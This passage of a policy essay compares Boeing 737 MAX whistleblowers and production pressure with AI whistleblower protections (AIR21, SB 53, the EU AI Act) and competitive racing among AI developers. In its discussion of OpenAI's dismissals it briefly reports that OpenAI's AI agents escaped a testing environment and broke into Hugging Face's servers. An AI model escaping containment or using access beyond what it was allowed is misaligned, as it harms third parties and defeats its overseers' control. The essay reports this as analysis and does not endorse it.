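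This borrowed procedure is the strongest link between the Boeing cases and AI law, because campaigners for AI protections rarely cite the Boeing insiders. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, lists "airlines under AIR21 in 2000" among earlier laws for single industries, alongside those for nuclear energy and Wall Street. National Law Review gives a very similar list. Both cite the statute as the precedent, rather than the people who relied on it. Sayidali and colleagues draw their lessons from Enron and the 2008 financial crisis.

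The debates over Boeing and AI whistleblowers share more politicians than arguments. Blumenthal chaired Senate hearings on Boeing and on AI insiders in 2024, but Boeing did not come up at the AI hearing. Marsha Blackburn questioned Ortberg about retaliation six weeks before she co-sponsored Grassley's bill.

Unlike AIR21, the bill doesn't protect someone who refuses to carry out an unlawful order. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. They add that the bill leaves out people who work for outside organisations that test a developer's models, although these testers may be the first to notice that a developer is reporting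 results selectively.

### What California and the EU protect

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower than the federal bill but already law. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, explains that the law protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors, outside auditors and most other staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

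A protected report must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Employers cannot use a contract to silence the people the law covers. Congress may displace some of these protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a draft that would override state AI laws.

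Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has protected whistleblowers since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. It extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection again covers reports of illegality, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger that breaks no US rule may still breach the Act.

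### The Boeing reports at an AI developer

Suppose an employee writes to the head of a model launch, much as Pierson wrote to Campbell, that exhausted staff are rushing the safety tests and the company should pause. She cannot name a fault in the model or a rule that anyone has broken. The federal bill would probably not protect her, because the danger she describes is not specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to exclude highly speculative fears. SB 53's standard is even stricter. Her strongest claim in California or Europe would be that the rush had made the company break its legal duties on safety.

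An outsider could check her facts against overtime records and test schedules. But those facts, like Pierson's figures on Renton, would show strain, not that the product was unsafe. She might also struggle, as Pierson did with the NTSB, to find an agency that saw the matter as its job.

A report of falsified records, like Barnett's, is much more likely to be protected at an AI developer. An engineer might find, for example, that a colleague has logged safety tests nobody ran. If the company sent the log to a federal agency, it may well have broken federal law, and the federal bill would protect the engineer's report. If the log stayed inside the company, the falsehood might not break any federal law. It might break California's rules, but the federal bill does not cover violations of state law, and SB 53 would protect the engineer only if safety risks were part of the job.

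An investigator could compare the log with the company's computing records, as the FAA compared Boeing's paperwork with the parts it could account for. But the FAA had rules on record-keeping, the power to inspect the plant and staff who understood its quality system. No US agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so a regulator receiving the engineer's report might have to acquire both the expertise and the access needed to investigate it.

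A dispute like Salehpour's, over a safety margin, would be the hardest to handle. A researcher might believe that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are too weak, while managers cite tests that they say prove otherwise. The danger is specific, and large enough to meet SB 53's threshold. Under the federal bill, though, the company could present its tests as an appropriate response, as Boeing did with its fatigue test. The researcher would then have to argue about the quality of the science just to qualify for protection.

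Checking that report would require a team able to test the model. Salehpour's dispute remains unsettled even though Boeing's specification sets a numerical limit that both sides can refer to. AI developers have no comparable shared measure of how much risk a safeguard may leave. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by a legal research institute, proposes a designated government hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly to keep trade secrets from competitors. This would meet Saunders's request for a point of contact, but the office would still need technical staff to judge this kind of dispute.

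### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

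Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers said in their letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. The researchers also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

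The public evidence does not show which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar unresolved dispute over the dismissal of a senior OpenAI safety executive. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

AIR21's burden of proof favours the employee and is designed for this kind of conflict. Grassley's bill would adopt it, but the three researchers might not benefit, because that burden of proof helps only people who have made a protected report. The bill protects reports to government or to people inside the company, so a report to METR, a private organisation, might not qualify. OpenAI could still enforce its confidentiality rules against disclosures that the bill does not protect. A warning about an unreleased model will nearly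 always contain confidential information, so a developer that wants to punish the person who gave it can usually cite a breach of confidentiality as the reason.

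## Production pressure at Boeing and racing between AI developers

Laws against retaliation protect a person who reports a danger, but they do not reduce the pressure that contributed to it. Boeing was under two kinds of pressure. It hurried to offer the MAX before Airbus's A320neo took its customers, and this shaped the aircraft's design, including MCAS. It also tried to finish ordered aircraft faster, which affected conditions at its Renton factory, and Pierson's evidence concerns this second pressure.

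### The race with Airbus

The A320neo, an Airbus A320 with more efficient engines, competes directly with the 737. When Airbus announced it, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), Boeing chose to modify the 737 because this was faster and cheaper, and because the FAA could certify the result as a variant of the existing 737, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. This choice left Boeing with the handling problem that MCAS was meant to correct.

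The House investigation found "tremendous financial pressure" on the MAX programme to compete with the A320neo, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. From 2012, the conference room where senior managers met had one clock counting down to the first aircraft's power-up and another to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the clocks were an "excitement generator", though he also said that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras. The clocks are evidence that managers cared about dates, but they don't establish that anyone skipped a test to meet one.

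A safety feature that Boeing left out of the MAX provides better evidence. Synthetic airspeed estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the ordinary speed sensors fail. The estimate uses the angle of attack, so if it disappears, pilots can infer that an angle-of-attack sensor may have failed. The 787 already had the feature. In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the plan to keep pilot training short. A year later an internal document recommended it anyway, as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft.

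According to an engineer's internal complaint, staff proposed the feature three times and managers rejected it over cost and training. An engineer who had argued for the feature told a Senate committee that his manager said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn said he first heard of the proposal from the press.

The reported objections to synthetic airspeed were more about cost than schedule. Airlines would have had to pay for simulator sessions, which would have made the MAX harder to sell against the A320neo. The House committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, although the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem without it and still crashed.

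### The push for more aircraft

Boeing pushed for faster deliveries because the MAX was selling well. By October 2018, customers had ordered nearly 4,700. Boeing's Renton factory raised 737 production from 42 a month in 2014 to 47 in 2017 and 52 from June 2018. Boeing planned to build 57 a month in 2019 but never reached that rate. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. The House committee used that estimate to calculate a profit of $624 million to $780 million a month at peak output.

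In Pierson's account, the trouble began with late parts. Mechanics could not finish a job until the part arrived, and by then the aircraft had often moved on, so they did the work out of sequence. On 9 June 2018, when he wrote to Campbell, 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the Renton factory. The factory did not have enough mechanics, electricians and technicians to catch up, so it relied on overtime. The Seattle Times, which the House committee cites, reported that some employees worked nine weekends in a row and others called in sick to get a day's rest.

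Handovers between shifts also suffered when managers replaced the daily meetings for passing on information with one large status meeting per shift. Pierson saw crews who were unsure which work their colleagues had properly completed. At the new meetings, programme leaders grilled junior managers about late work in front of a hundred or more colleagues, whether or not the junior managers could have prevented the delays.

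The last step, that tired and hurried crews missed inspections, is partly Pierson's inference from his years in the Navy and industry, though he also told Campbell that employees were "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". Boeing answered that he had given no specific information about any particular defect. Pierson was warning about the process that was supposed to catch defects, whereas Boeing's answer would be a fair reply to a claim about one aircraft.

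By Pierson's account, when he asked Campbell in July to stop the line, Campbell replied, "We can't do that. I can't do that," and added that the military does not have to make a profit. A week later Dennis Muilenburg told analysts that output was still rising. By early September Renton was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, up from 26,600 on 30 August. Some work groups asked their managers about a pause, but the managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airline customers and the share price.

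Airbus is not among those reasons. A company with thousands of unfilled orders and no rival would have had most of the same reasons to keep the production line moving, although Boeing's customers could turn to Airbus if they tired of waiting. The delivery push is therefore weaker evidence than the launch race of how competition affects safety.

### The argument from Boeing to AI

Racing pressure is the push to cut or hurry safety work because a competitor may get ahead. The argument that Boeing's history is a warning about racing pressure in AI has five premises:

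- Competition rewards the company that moves fastest.
- Safety work takes time and money, so it is what companies cut.
- Employees see the cuts before outsiders do.
- Those employees cannot stop the line.
- Frontier AI developers are in the same position.

Published comparisons between Boeing and AI developers tend to rely on the crashes and leave out the insiders. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors, and that shortcuts and pressure on inspectors led directly to the two crashes. They mention the inspectors only as a group. The evidence for the design choices is good. It is less certain that pressure on inspectors caused the crashes, because the representative who questioned MCAS in 2016 received wrong answers, and the emails do not show threats.

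*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses the MAX between two other examples: the Ford Pinto, a car with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions, and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal. The passage on Boeing mentions the rivalry with Airbus, the time pressure and the 346 deaths, but no insider. The paper also argues that good intentions may not help, because a developer that follows rigorous safety procedures will be slower and so risks losing to one that does not. Even companies that want to take care may be drawn into the race.

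Barkett and colleagues make the fullest recent use of the Boeing case, comparing AI developers with Boeing, NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They examine the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously, and even while a company completes every safety procedure. They name no Boeing insider either, but they suggest studying the testimony of people who left AI developers, including Kokotajlo and Saunders.

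The premises about employees therefore need separate support. Pierson is the obvious witness in the Boeing case, but he did not know about MCAS, and the disorder he saw probably did not cause the crashes.

### Does competition reward speed?

There is direct evidence that executives in AI think so. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the launch of its AI search engine in February 2023: "A race starts today... we're going to move fast." Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, warned in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later".

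Moving fast can win a company orders and later do it serious harm. Boeing's MAX became the fastest-selling airliner in history before regulators grounded it. But competition does not always lead to disaster. Airbus was in the same race, and its A320neo had not had a fatal crash when the MAX was grounded. One possible reason is that Airbus had moved first and Boeing had to catch up. If so, the most dangerous developer in an AI race may be the one that has just fallen behind.

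Barkett and colleagues admit that they chose their cases because investigators had documented them well. They say the cases establish how these dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Estimating that frequency would require studying companies that hurried and had no accident.

### Haste and delay at AI developers

At the Senate hearing in September 2024, Saunders and Toner described companies setting release dates before the safety work was done. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, cites a July 2024 Washington Post article in which OpenAI employees said the company had "failed" the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. The paper concludes that developers mostly put off dealing with catastrophic risks and that competition is driving "a race to the bottom".

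More recent evidence points the same way but does not prove that racing was the cause. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left several developers between 2024 and 2026, some of whom said that products had taken priority over safety. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a containment failure of a kind that can also happen at a company that is not rushing.

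They concede that the departures and the developers' repeated changes to their safety policies could also mean that the companies are learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking what prompts the policy changes, which should follow new information about safety if a company is learning and competitors' moves if it is giving way to racing pressure. Researchers could test this with the policies that developers have already published.

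Anthropic provides the clearest evidence against the second premise. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

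A leading developer can put safety work ahead of its schedule, at least for a few weeks, but the effect on the wider race looks small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its delay does not bind its rivals.

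A limit shared by all the developers would solve that problem, because no company would fall behind its competitors by slowing down. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests defining the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

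Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The proposal shows that OpenAI's leaders see a reason to coordinate, but it doesn't yet show that they would hold back a model because of it.

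### What insiders can see and stop

Each of Boeing's insiders saw only their own part of the company. Pierson could see the factory but not the flaw in MCAS, and the engineers who asked about MCAS had no reason to know about the overtime at Renton. The premise that employees see danger first is true of Boeing only if it refers to employees as a group.

The gap in expertise between insiders and outsiders may be wider at AI developers than at Boeing. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so expertise collects inside the companies and the gap widens each year. An airline mechanic or a foreign regulator can take apart a 737, but few people outside a developer can examine an unreleased model at all.

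Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, told Pierson that even he could not stop the line. Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, or the FAA could have. Anthropic's delay also came from its chief executive. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to halt a release and having them report outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer each safety objection in writing. Boeing answered Pierson in writing without stopping the line, so the second measure would do little without the first.

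### What the FAA could measure

The last premise, that AI developers are in the same position, is the weakest. After the door plug accident in January 2024, the FAA capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026.

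That brought Boeing back to the rate it was increasing from when Pierson wrote to Campbell. Its next step is 52 a month, the rate Renton reached in June 2018. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's commercial aircraft business, says the company will increase the rate only when a safety risk assessment shows that production is stable. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that even 47 is taking longer than planned because wing production has lagged. The rivalry with Airbus continues, however. According to Reuters' *Boeing weighs 737 ramp-up to approach Airbus production targets, Air Current reports* (2026), Boeing is considering going beyond its stated goal of 63 a month to get closer to Airbus's targets.

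A production cap works because aircraft are easy to count. No US agency has a similar power over AI developers, and it is not obvious what such an agency would count. It could limit the number of models released, but that number is a poor measure of how dangerous each model is, and Kaplan's objections to perplexity show how hard it is to find a better unit.

The FAA could compare each aircraft with an approved design. Boeing logged every production defect it found in a database, and engineers and quality staff had to approve fixes for the more serious ones. Pierson could quantify the rise in defects only because that record existed. Barkett and colleagues note that AI failures are more diffuse and that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is normal or a warning sign.

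These advantages helped with factory faults but not with MCAS, because its flaw was in the approved design and so was present even in a perfectly built aircraft. An AI model's weaknesses are likewise present in every copy, and copying a model doesn't depend on overworked mechanics. The race to launch the MAX is therefore a closer parallel for AI developers than production pressure in the factory, and the engineers who asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor have more in common with AI safety researchers than Pierson does.

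### Whether penalties restrain haste

The threat of punishment might slow a company down when a regulator cannot do so beforehand. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because its employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million. By Moody's estimate, that was the profit on 16 to 20 MAX aircraft, which Boeing would build in less than two weeks at a rate of 52 a month.

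In 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement, which reopened the possibility of a trial, but it later asked the court to drop the case. The judge did so in November 2025, more than six years after the second crash, though he made clear that he disagreed, according to Wicho's Spanish blog post *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025). Wicho expects the decision to spare Boeing a trial for good.

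A manager deciding in June 2018 whether to pause the production line would have weighed an immediate delay to hundreds of millions of dollars in profit against a penalty that might come years later or never. The grounding and the production cap were much harder to ignore because they immediately stopped or limited sales. But both came after an accident, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues point out that regulation imposed only after an accident cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

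*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making frontier AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophes in advance by requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would require a minimum of safety work before covering them. Insurers can use decades of accident records to price coverage for a new airliner, but they have no such records for catastrophes caused by AI, so they would have to judge each developer's safety work themselves.
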